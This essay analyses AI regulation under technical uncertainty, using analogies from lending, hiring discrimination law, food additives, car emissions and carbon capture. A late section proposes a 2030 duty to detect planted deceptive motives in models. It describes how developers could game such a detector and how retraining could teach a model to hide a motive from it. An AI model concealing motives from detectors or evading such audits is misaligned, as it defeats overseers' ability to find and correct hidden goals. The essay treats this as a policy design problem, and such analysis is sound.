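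Strict rules can also prevent learning. Pindyck mentions a climate model by Kelly and Kolstad in which it can make sense to emit more now, because higher concentrations reveal more about the damage. The same logic applies to lending. If the law bans automated lending, nobody will find out how well debiasing works on real applicants. A legislator could instead permit limited use and make lenders report the results.

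### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from advanced models, saying that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". That year *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argued that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". Option value supports part of this argument, since an expensive rule that is hard to repeal needs better grounds than one legislators can easily drop.

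Casper and colleagues object that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers tend to study whatever is easiest to measure. For instance, a model trained not to make harmful statements about a group can still have subtler biases in how it describes people. A clean record may also mean little. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. They complain that five of the article's 17 authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. The article now carries a note saying that several authors have unlisted affiliations. Those ties are a good reason to read the article's argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

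The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. Bommasani and colleagues also called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role in these.

The harder disagreement is about substantive rules against harms that might be permanent, where requiring a high standard of proof can lead to very large losses. In the lending example with working reviews, having no rule is best only if the chance of failure is below about 16%. A legislator who waits to act until failure looks more likely than not could accept an expected loss of 50 when the revisable rule would have reduced it to 17.5.

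Casper and colleagues may underestimate the burden of process rules, however. They call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which is fair for registration but less obviously so for independent risk assessments. They respond that leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list, but this doesn't address the burden on small newcomers that have made no such promises.

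### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, go furthest in arguing for keeping options open. They assume that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that governments will have to oversee it and will need years to learn how. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy rules for now while preparing to write good ones. That means testing models, hiring experts, protecting whistleblowers, improving security against theft, and requiring companies to report on their models.

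The strategy is "radical" because of how much its proponents would spend. They would fund a measure with a 5% chance of helping and a 95% chance of being useless. But they expect the burden on companies to be very small. They estimate that a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

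Winter and Bullock also apply the argument to decisions not to regulate. A 2025 bill in Congress would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. They think Congress would probably never have reversed the ban or replaced the state laws with federal ones, because it passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

Officials with new powers might use them too early. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians can supervise the officials, and that collecting information gives them little power to abuse. This reply is more convincing for reporting duties than for their proposal to let agencies redefine which models a law covers. They admit that the proposal takes some control away from legislators, and they would limit how much authority an agency receives.

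They worry more about governments abusing their power, and cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic. In their view, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for its position in contract negotiations. For this reason, they leave broader emergency powers out of their proposal.

People who want strict licensing or a ban now will find these measures too weak. Winter and Bullock answer that strict rules can do more harm than the risks they address, and that research would continue in authoritarian states. They add that supporters of stricter rules should back these measures anyway, because the stricter ones have no realistic chance of passing soon. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, presented the proposal in his newsletter, *Import AI 456*, as a third way between regulating and not regulating. It suits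 industry, since companies would rather send reports than face restrictions, but the reports could still be useful.

Timing is a bigger problem. Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare rules that take effect when a set condition occurs, but they don't specify what evidence should trigger them. Suppose that in the lending example the loss from preparing this way is only 2 if the fix matures. If the fix is as likely to fail as to mature, preparing beats a revisable rule with working reviews only if the loss on failure stays below 33, so officials would have to prevent about two thirds of the harm that having no rule would cause. They would have to notice that the fix had failed, convince legislators and get a rule passed before most of the damage occurred. Even the EU's fast-tracked amendment of the AI Act took eight months.

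## Duties that name a result and follow the state of the art

Legislators can avoid some of this delay by writing a duty that adjusts as technology improves, without amendment. A performance standard sets a result and lets firms switch methods when a better one appears. A state-of-the-art clause also raises the required result as methods improve.

### Four drafts of one duty

Suppose a legislator wants to stop hiring systems from marking applicants down because of their race or sex. The duty could take any of these forms:

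- A named method: "The provider must delete applicants' names before the system reads their CVs."
- A result: "Changing the race or sex that a CV suggests must not change the interview rate by more than one percentage point."
- A management process: "The provider must put a named manager in charge of preventing bias, assess the system every year and keep the records."
- A safety case: "The provider must demonstrate to the regulator, by any method, that the system is free of such bias wherever employers will use it."

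If a rule requires providers to delete names from CVs, an inspector can easily check whether they comply. But a CV can reveal race in other ways, and providers would have to keep deleting names even after engineers found a better method.

If the law requires a result, the provider can choose whether to reach it with new instructions, edited activations or a different model. The drafter still has to set the limit and choose the test. Some of the models whose activations Karvonen and Marks edited would not have met a one-point limit. The test has to include realistic details such as the employer's name. The common measures of fairness conflict, so the drafter also has to choose one.

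A provider can carry out the management process whether or not debiasing works, and so can a provider whose system discriminates.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made offshore oil operators write them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a developer of advanced AI could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it can be trusted despite being able to cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Interpretability matters most for showing that a model can be trusted. If interpretability research fails, a developer may still have a case based on inability or outside controls. The regulator needs enough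 expertise to recognise a bad argument.

### Who decides what the state of the art is

Under Article 8 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements, taking into account "the generally acknowledged state of the art". The European Commission's *Article 8*, a web page that gives the text with a non-binding summary, paraphrases this as "the latest developments in AI technology". The two phrases could require quite different things. For example, a debiasing method published last month is a recent development but is not yet generally acknowledged.

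German courts have long treated such wording as important. In a 1978 case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, Germany's Constitutional Court distinguished three standards. "Generally recognised rules of technology" are those that most practitioners already accept. The "state of technology" covers the most advanced methods available to engineers, even if most firms have not adopted them. The "state of science and technology" covers the precautions scientists consider necessary, even if engineers cannot build them yet. The AI Act's wording is closest to the generally recognised rules, which change most slowly.

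The Act doesn't appoint anyone to announce that the state of the art has moved. The committees that write technical standards will make much of that decision, because following a harmonised standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity, as the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* explains. The provider can usually rely on the standard even after researchers find a better method, so its duty effectively becomes stricter when the committee revises the standard.

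Pollution law gives officials a larger role. Under the US Clean Water Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) identifies the "best available technology economically achievable" for an industry. It sets the legal limit at the amount of pollution a plant using that technology would discharge, and plants can meet the limit in any way they like. The limit stays the same until the agency recalculates it, which may not happen for decades. The EPA set limits for wastewater from steam power plants in 1982 and did not thoroughly revise them until 2015. Even then it chose settling ponds, the old technology, as the best available for some of the waste, and a federal appeals court rejected that choice in 2019. The EU has a more regular procedure for industrial emissions. Officials, firms and environmental groups compare the performance of existing plants, the Commission publishes conclusions,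 and permit authorities then have four years to make plants comply.

The best available method may still be poor. Under the Clean Water Act, a plant has to do only as well as the best technology its industry can afford. The AI Act similarly requires providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design, but it also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, which providers initially judge for themselves. The German court was stricter about nuclear power, holding that the authorities had to refuse a licence if engineers could not yet build a precaution that science required. A drafter who writes "state of the art" without saying what happens when the best method is inadequate has probably chosen the lenient rule by accident.

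### The less discriminatory alternative

American employment discrimination law contains something like a state-of-the-art clause. Since 1971, the Supreme Court has read Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to cover disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group more than another. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the steps of a claim. A worker first shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

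As debiasing improves, a fairer model that nobody could build when an employer bought its system may be available as an ordinary software option five years later. An employer who refuses that alternative can then be liable under the same statute.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that less discriminatory alternatives to an algorithm almost always exist. Two equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people, so they can select different shares of men and women. Black and colleagues want the law to make firms search for the fairer one before they use a model. How hard a firm must search would depend partly on "the state of current research and available tools".

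Upstart, a lending company, voluntarily let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than White ones, and identified several alternatives whose performance fell within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own measure. Upstart declined the recommended approach, saying it would make its models unacceptably less accurate. The work took nearly two years even with the company's cooperation, and a rejected applicant suing the company would have had far less access.

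A firm could keep searching forever, so it needs a reason to stop. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, provide one. A firm repeats the same randomised training procedure and keeps the acceptable model with the smallest gap in selection rates. After t models (where t is more than 1), the chance that the next one will beat the best so far is at most

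p = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

Here δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The next model can at most close the current gap, so the expected improvement is at most that gap multiplied by p. The firm stops when this falls below the cost of training another model, divided by the value placed on each unit of improvement.

Suppose the best model so far has a gap of 10 percentage points and δ is 5%. After 61 models, p is about 0.11, so one more model would reduce the gap by at most 1.1 points on average. After 1,001 models, that limit falls to about 0.1 points. In tests on public credit, employment and housing data, actual gains fell faster, to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models. The models' gaps often varied by about 20%, while their accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. Training roughly 4 million small models cost about $165 in computing time. Commercial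 models use far more data, so they cost more to train and would probably vary less.

This method can show that repeating one training procedure is no longer worthwhile, but not whether a different procedure would do better. A firm could therefore use an outdated procedure and still prove that it had searched thoroughly.

Courts can't settle the question with numbers alone either. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) imagine a rule that selects exactly the right people in the firm's old data and everyone in its newer data. The rule is useless, even though it has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the newer data. They conclude that courts need a standard of reasonableness to judge whether a proposed alternative would work on new applicants.

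### What remains of the duty in 2026

The test is still federal law, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 and, as the National Law Review points out, an agency can't repeal it. But the executive branch now interprets it much more narrowly. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the commission's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. In the office's view, workplace requirements are presumptively job-related, and workers must prove that an alternative would serve the employer equally well, including on cost. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* describes the opinion as reversing the approach of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, which called for employers to look for alternatives when they validated an employment test.

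The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, so workers can still sue and judges can disagree with it. The EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to a National Law Review account of its agenda.

The two sides disagree about whether searching for a fairer model is itself discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer's purpose is to alter the racial balance. It cites New Haven's fire department, which discarded a promotion exam on which White firefighters had done best. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this violated Title VII. Black and colleagues reply that a developer who compares models makes no decision about any individual because of race, though they accept that some debiasing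 methods, such as training a model to equalise selection rates, may raise legal concerns. If courts adopt the office's view, employers could have less freedom to reduce disparities even as better debiasing gives them more ways to do so.

### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, imposed a duty of reasonable care that could also have become more demanding as research progressed. A court could have asked what a careful firm would do with the methods then available. But a firm that followed the act's other requirements, many of which concerned documents, was presumed to have used reasonable care.

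Colorado's AI Act was due to start on 1 February 2026. Legislators failed to amend its substance in both their regular 2025 session and a special session (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*), but they did postpone the start to 30 June 2026. xAI sued on 9 April (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026), and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

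Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May and passed it on 12 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

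Holland & Knight (2026) note that the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination is gone. A business must instead tell people when it uses a covered system and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, describe the system's role in plain language. The person affected can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The reviewer must not simply accept the system's output. They must also have access to information about the output's "principal factors", which may be hard to provide for a large neural network.

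Discrimination by an AI system is still illegal in Colorado, but only under older state and federal laws. The new act divides fault between developers and deployers when someone sues under those laws. Less than four weeks after the governor signed the act, the Office of Legal Counsel issued its narrow reading of the main federal law.

### The Delaney Clause

In these examples, the duty rises when firms can do more. A duty can also rise because inspectors can detect more, which caused decades of trouble in American food law. The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, bans any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Chemists at the time often measured residues in parts per million. By the 1980s they could detect many substances in parts per billion, and some in parts per trillion. Tests now found carcinogens in food that had once seemed free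 of them, although the food might not have changed.

Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks. The Food and Drug Administration wanted to exempt two dyes from a similar clause for colourings, after estimating that their lifetime cancer risks were at most one in 9 million and one in 19 billion. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the law allowed no such exception. The EPA tried the same approach with pesticide residues in processed food, and another appeals court rejected it in 1992. The ban could even make food less safe by keeping out a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while a more dangerous old one stayed on the market.

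In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and instead required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" for them. The ban still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA used the version for colourings to revoke its approval of Red No. 3 in food because the dye caused cancer in male rats, though the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans.

A rule against any "detectable" bias in hiring would have the same flaw. Suppose a system selects about half the applicants from each of two groups. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a standard statistical test can detect a gap of about 4.4 percentage points, and with 100,000 in each, a gap of about 0.44. A large employer would break the law with a system that a small employer could use freely. Better interpretability would cause a similar problem if the law banned any trace of bias in a model's internals.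 Legislators can avoid this by setting a tolerance, such as one percentage point, if they are willing to say how much bias they will accept.

### When nobody can measure the result

The main objection to results-based duties is that regulators can't enforce a result they can't measure. An inspector can measure what happens when the name on a CV changes, but can't yet measure whether a model has a hidden motive, because audits often miss one. Some results also become harder to measure because governments stop collecting data. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration moved to end a 60-year-old requirement for tens of thousands of employers to report their workforce demographics each year.

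When a law defines the required result vaguely, firms can substitute paperwork, which is called symbolic compliance, and the duty can gradually become one of producing documents. The sociologist Lauren Edelman surveyed 346 American organisations for a 1992 study of how employers responded to civil rights law. Many had created anti-discrimination offices and written policies, which signalled compliance whether or not hiring changed. In later work, Edelman and colleagues found that judges had increasingly accepted such offices and policies as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

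Safety cases can also become paperwork exercises. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, an official review found that this had happened to its safety case because those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

There is similar evidence from AI law. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, so outsiders can't tell how many of the others were breaking it. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed 161 studies and found that companies increasingly use responsible-AI toolkits and guidelines, but staff often lack the training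 and support to use them well. They recommend rules that favour "substantive accountability over procedural compliance". Most of the studies rely on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of what staff experience than of whether the companies' systems became fairer.

Supporters of process duties can reply that some processes do change results. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, but making particular staff or committees responsible for progress was followed by broad increases. Black and colleagues add that a duty to search for fairer models would give audits a purpose, since most proposals require firms to document a disparity but not to act on it. The search would also leave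 evidence, so a court could ask a firm why it had rejected a fairer model it had found.

These replies are convincing for hiring, where someone can eventually count who got the jobs. They are much weaker for a hidden motive, which may produce no visible result until it causes harm. That makes the second of the four cases, in which the fix works but nobody can verify it, the hardest for these duties. A regulator can't confirm that a developer has reached the required result, and a worker can't prove that a better model exists. The generally acknowledged state of the art may not change either, because experts have little reason to acknowledge a method they can't check.

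If the technical fix fails, a duty to achieve a set result acts as a ban unless legislators postpone it, while a duty to follow the state of the art may allow the harm to continue because no firm can do better. These duties work best when a fix is partial and measurable, as debiasing is for open hiring models, because officials can then tighten the limit as methods improve.

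## Deadlines meant to force a technology into being

Officials can tighten a limit as methods improve only if somebody improves the methods. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso note in *Innovation and Technology Policy* (2007) that even a best-available-technology rule seldom rewards a firm for inventing something better, so firms may not try. A technology-forcing rule sets the limit first, and firms then have to find a way to meet it.

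A rule meant to force a technology into being needs a target that current technology can't meet, a deadline, a penalty, and an escape clause in case the technology isn't developed in time. The escape clause is probably the hardest part to draft. Firms will plan on using it if it is easy to invoke, but without one, legislators may have to choose at the last moment between shutting down an industry and abandoning their own law.

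Technology-forcing deadlines usually require firms to turn existing prototypes into products. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) defines a technology-forcing standard as one that firms can meet with technology that has worked in experiments or pilot projects but is not yet ready for wide commercial use. A legislator who demands something that no laboratory has done is taking a much bigger risk.

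### The 1970 Clean Air Act

In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted to require emission controls on cars sold in the county. The county's lawyers advised that a requirement would be void until a satisfactory device was on the market, which gave carmakers a good reason not to sell one. By the end of the decade the engineer Eugene Houdry had built a rudimentary catalytic converter, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*. A converter passes exhaust over metals such as platinum, which help turn pollutants into less harmful gases. In 1969 the US government sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls, and they settled.

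In 1970, Congress lost patience and required 1975 models to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons than the 1970 limits allowed, and 1976 models to make a similar cut in nitrogen oxides. Cars had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles, and a company could be liable for up to $10,000 for each car that did not comply. Edmund Muskie, the bill's chief sponsor in the Senate, accepted that industries would have "to do what seems to be impossible at the present time."

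The head of the EPA could suspend the 1975 limits for one year, but only after finding that the delay was essential to the public interest, that the company had tried in good faith to meet them, that it had shown the technology was unavailable, and that a study by the National Academy of Sciences did not indicate otherwise. Only Congress could grant a longer delay.

Five manufacturers applied for the extra year in spring 1972. The EPA had data on 500 test cars, of which one met the limits, and nobody had driven any of them 50,000 miles. The agency refused the applications anyway, because it predicted that the companies could comply in time. It used this formula:

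emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

To estimate Ford's hydrocarbon emissions as its cars aged, the EPA multiplied their emissions at 4,000 miles by an average factor of 0.80, which meant that the cars would get cleaner. The Academy had used a factor of 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would therefore reach 0.24 by the EPA's estimate and 0.75 by the Academy's. The limit was 0.41, so the car would pass only by the EPA's estimate. General Motors had no suitable test car, so the EPA calculated what its engines would emit with a converter that other companies, mainly Ford, had tested.

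The companies sued, and in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), Judge Leventhal held that the agency could rely on predictions but had to show they were reliable. He decided how much proof to demand by considering which mistake would do more damage. An EPA official had argued that if the agency wrongly refused a suspension, it could relax the limits later, but that it probably couldn't take back a suspension it had wrongly granted. Leventhal pointed out that relaxing the limits late would punish whichever company had prepared best. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and cleaner cars drove worse, so Ford would be selling inferior cars against rivals that had done less.

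A year's delay, on the other hand, would add little pollution, because the 1974 limits already required large cuts. The court therefore considered wrongly refusing the delay the greater risk and sent the case back to the EPA. Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges could assess the engineering. He wanted the companies to have a proper chance to challenge the EPA's methods before it decided.

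The way the court weighed the two possible errors depended on those earlier cuts. If suspending a deadline for a year could let a developer release a model that did lasting harm, the same reasoning could support refusing the suspension. A drafter who wants courts to weigh the errors that way should say so in the statute.

### What the deadline achieved

In April 1973 the EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, granted the extra year but set interim limits. For hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, these were about half the 1974 limits, strict enough that about 81% of 1975 cars had catalytic converters. The EPA also had to make sure drivers could buy unleaded petrol, because lead damages the catalyst.

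Congress postponed the original limits again in 1977. The table gives the national limits in grams per mile, drawn from the history in Chen, Abeles and colleagues' *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (2004).

| Pollutant | 1974 limit | Original target | 1975 limit | Target applied from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 3.0 | 0.41 by 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
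| Carbon monoxide | 28 | 3.4 by 1975 | 15 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.1 | 0.4 by 1976 | 3.1 | 1994 |

Even in 1981 and 1982, about a third of petrol cars had waivers from the carbon monoxide limit. The deadline failed to make every car comply in 1975, but it did get converters into most new cars within five years, after carmakers had left them largely unused for more than a decade.

Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues found in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that new American cars' emissions of air pollutants per mile have fallen by over 99% since 1967. They attribute between half and all of the fall to emission standards, based on comparisons between California and the rest of the country, and between vehicle types, model years and pollutants that faced different limits.

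Chen and colleagues put the cost of emission controls at roughly $875 to $1,350 for a 1981 car, in 2002 dollars. Regulators had tended to underestimate costs and carmakers to overestimate them, with the carmakers further off. Jacobsen and colleagues estimate that the limits that applied in the 2000s and 2010s had benefits of 10 to 15 times their costs.

They still don't consider the standards cost-effective. The limits apply mainly to new cars, while most of the pollution comes from cars more than 10 to 15 years old. Stricter limits also make new cars more expensive, so people keep the old ones longer. An AI deadline that covered only new models could have a similar effect if developers kept selling older models to avoid it.

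### California's electric cars

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) tried to force a bigger change by requiring zero-emission vehicles to make up 2% of large carmakers' production for sale in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice that meant battery cars, and batteries improved more slowly than the regulators had expected.

CARB softened the rule several times. It dropped the early targets in 1996 and began giving partial credit for very clean petrol cars in 1998, according to its summary *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004). The seven largest carmakers committed in 1996 to make and sell zero-emission vehicles, and General Motors began leasing its electric EV1 but put only about 1,100 on the road. In 2001 CARB cut the 2003 requirement to 2%, which WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001)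 described as an apparent admission that batteries were still too expensive and limited. By the start of 2003 a court had blocked the reduced requirement.

CARB revived the mandate with stricter rules in 2012 and 2022. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Electric-Vehicle Legislation in California* reports that electric cars made up about 12% of the state's sales in 2021, so California passed the original 10% target about 18 years late. Zero-emission vehicles reached 29.1% of sales in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Daily Bruin (2025), although buyers were then rushing to use a federal tax credit before it expired. By June 2025 the federal government had moved to revoke California's permission to enforce the newest rules, a move that CARB's *Zero-emission Vehicle Regulation* calls illegal.

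It is hard to say how much the 1990 mandate advanced electric cars. It may have prompted the EV1, and it kept some engineers working on electric cars. But phone and laptop makers also paid for better batteries, as did governments and carmakers elsewhere. California's partial credits at least brought it cleaner petrol cars in the meantime, which a rule that accepted only battery cars would not have done.

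### Carbon capture and "adequately demonstrated"

Congress wrote the 1970 car limits into the statute, but for power plants it told the EPA to set limits based on the best system of emission reduction that has been "adequately demonstrated". That phrase leaves the EPA some room to force new technology. In another 1973 case, about cement plants, the appeals court that decided *International Harvester* held that the agency could consider what an industry could fairly be expected to achieve later. But the EPA has to defend that expectation with evidence, so it can't simply choose an ambitious number the way Congress did for cars.

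In 2024 the EPA applied this test to carbon capture, which separates carbon dioxide from a plant's exhaust so that the operator can store it underground. Coal plants that intended to run beyond 2038, and new gas plants that would run most of the time, had to capture 90% of their carbon dioxide by 2032. The agency pointed to working projects such as Boundary Dam, a Canadian coal plant. Opponents replied that no full-size power plant had sustained 90% capture for years at a time. Plants would also need pipelines and storage sites, which are much harder to provide than unleaded petrol.

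The EPA repealed these requirements on 14 September 2026, estimating savings of $310 billion by 2047 (Jones, 2026, *EPA Power Repeal Tests Clean Air Act Limits*). The repeal was due to take effect on 16 November, and a group of states and cities challenged it in court on 1 October (Jones, 2026, *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*). The agency has also proposed to drop all its remaining greenhouse gas limits for power plants, arguing that this part of the Clean Air Act does not authorise them. The case will probably lead the administration to criticise a technology it has promoted at other times (SEJ, 2026, *Trump’s Power Plant Air Rule Revives Old Carbon Capture Dispute*).

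The rule lasted less than two and a half years, and its deadline was eight years away. A utility that expected a new administration to repeal it would have saved money by doing nothing. Ford faced the same problem, except that the utility could anticipate it.

### When forcing works

American regulators tried to force carmakers to adopt air bags at about the same time as emissions controls. They wanted new cars to have front-seat protection that worked without a seat belt by July 1973, but progress was uneven. In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) argue that implementation explains much of the difference between the two programmes. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of Gerard and Lave's earlier work, carmakers took the EPA more seriously because it needed an act of Congress to postpone its deadlines, while the safety regulator could postpone its own. Lee and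 colleagues think this explanation neglects the technology, since carmakers and their suppliers had to develop complicated systems together.

Both explanations seem partly right. The converter was a known concept, and carmakers' suppliers wanted to sell catalysts. Inspectors had only a few large carmakers to watch and could measure grams per mile at the exhaust pipe. The penalty was partly believable because carmakers expected the government to enforce the interim limits, though nobody expected it to close an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs. California had a measurable target but no affordable battery. The carbon capture rule had a few working projects, but firms couldn't count on political support for it lasting until 2032.

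Regulators also have to know enough to set the target. Lee and colleagues warn that a regulator who misjudges the technology can force firms to develop something that is needlessly expensive or doesn't work. The EPA began with little information, partly because the 1969 settlement barred carmakers from sharing emissions research. Vinsel calls this an "information vacuum" in *Establishing the State of the Art*. The agency subpoenaed companies and held hearings to fill it.

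These conditions come from a handful of cases, and researchers are more likely to study a famous success than a forgotten deadline. Lee and colleagues cite substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals and equipment that removes sulphur from power-plant smoke as other successes, but successes alone can't show how often forcing fails.

### A 2030 deadline for detecting deception

Suppose a legislature passes this duty for the few companies that develop the most advanced models:

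"From 1 January 2030, a developer must detect at least 95% of the deceptive motives that an examiner plants in copies of its model, and must wrongly flag no more than 5% of clean copies."

A tool this good would be valuable. In the earlier example, where one model in ten had a hidden motive, a clean audit with a 15% detection rate lowered the chance of a hidden motive only from 10% to 8.6%. With the rates in this duty, a clean audit would lower it to about 0.6%, if real motives were as easy to find as planted ones.

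The stated rate is hard to prove. To be 95% confident that the tool catches at least 95% of planted motives, an examiner needs 59 altered copies, and the developer has to catch all of them. A tool that caught exactly 95% would have a 4.8% chance of a perfect score (0.95^59), but one that caught 99% would still fail about 45% of the time. The copies also need different motives, since 59 versions of one motive would mostly test whether the tool can find that motive. The law should therefore fix the number of copies and the number of misses allowed. Otherwise the examiner will in effect set the standard.

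The duty meets some of the conditions for forcing a technology. There are few firms, and the examiner can measure the score because it knows which copies are altered. But the technology is less proven than car emissions controls were in 1972, when one test car had already met the limits and the main questions were durability and mass production. Present interpretability tools miss most hidden motives in some tests. They are closer to the electric car in 1990, although interpretability may improve faster than batteries did.

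A threat to ban every new advanced model would be about as believable as a threat to shut down the American car industry. Developers might take a smaller penalty more seriously, such as a fee that rises each month or a rule limiting the model to supervised uses. If the deadline is suspended, an interim target already written into the law should apply. Developers that missed the original target could keep paying the fee during the suspension, so that a company that met it would not end up worse off than its rivals.

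How the deadline turns out depends on which of the four cases arrives:

- If detection works and outsiders can verify it, the deadline probably speeds up the research and gets the method adopted by slower firms. The remaining burden is the yearly test.
- If detection works but nobody can verify it on real deception, developers pass the planted test and release their models. Officials can't tell whether the tool also finds motives that arise on their own, so the certificate may promise more than anyone knows.
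- If detection works only in part, the likely result resembles 1973, with an interim limit of perhaps 60% and a later date for 95%. That could still be a large improvement.
- If detection fails, the duty becomes a ban or a series of postponements. People are protected only if the law also requires something that works without detection, such as outside controls on what the model can do.

Developers would certainly optimise for the test. Volkswagen wrote software that detected emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them, a scandal that led to $22 billion in payments. A developer could game a test less openly by tuning its tool on published examples of planted deception until the tool detected traces of the planting. The tool might then miss a motive that developed in ordinary training. Worse, a developer could keep retraining its model until the detector stopped raising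 alarms, which might teach the model to hide the motive instead of removing it.

Examiners could make this harder by keeping their planted motives secret, changing them every year and forbidding developers to train models against the official detector. They could also copy the EPA, which tests cars that people are already driving and can order a recall. If a released model turned out to have deceived its users, examiners would run the developer's tool on it and see whether the tool gave any warning. This would test the tool on real deception, but only on cases someone had already discovered by other means.

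## Obligations that start when a model passes a capability threshold

A capability trigger imposes a duty when a model or developer crosses a set threshold. A fixed deadline can impose the duty before anyone has built a model that needs it, or after a dangerous model has already been built. Legislators who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree on a trigger, since those who expect slow progress also expect the duty not to apply for years.

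### What a trigger consists of

A drafter has to decide what to measure, where to set the threshold, who reports that a model has crossed it, what duty then begins and whether that duty can end. California's legislators made these choices in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law measures training compute and sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers count the operations themselves, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results.

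A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains a model above the threshold or starts training one that it intends to take past that threshold. It must publish a short report with each frontier model it releases and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must then also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

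A large developer returns to the lower tier if its revenue falls far enough. The basic duties are permanent, because they apply to any company that "has trained" a frontier model. Safeguards don't take a model out of the law's scope, however effective they are.

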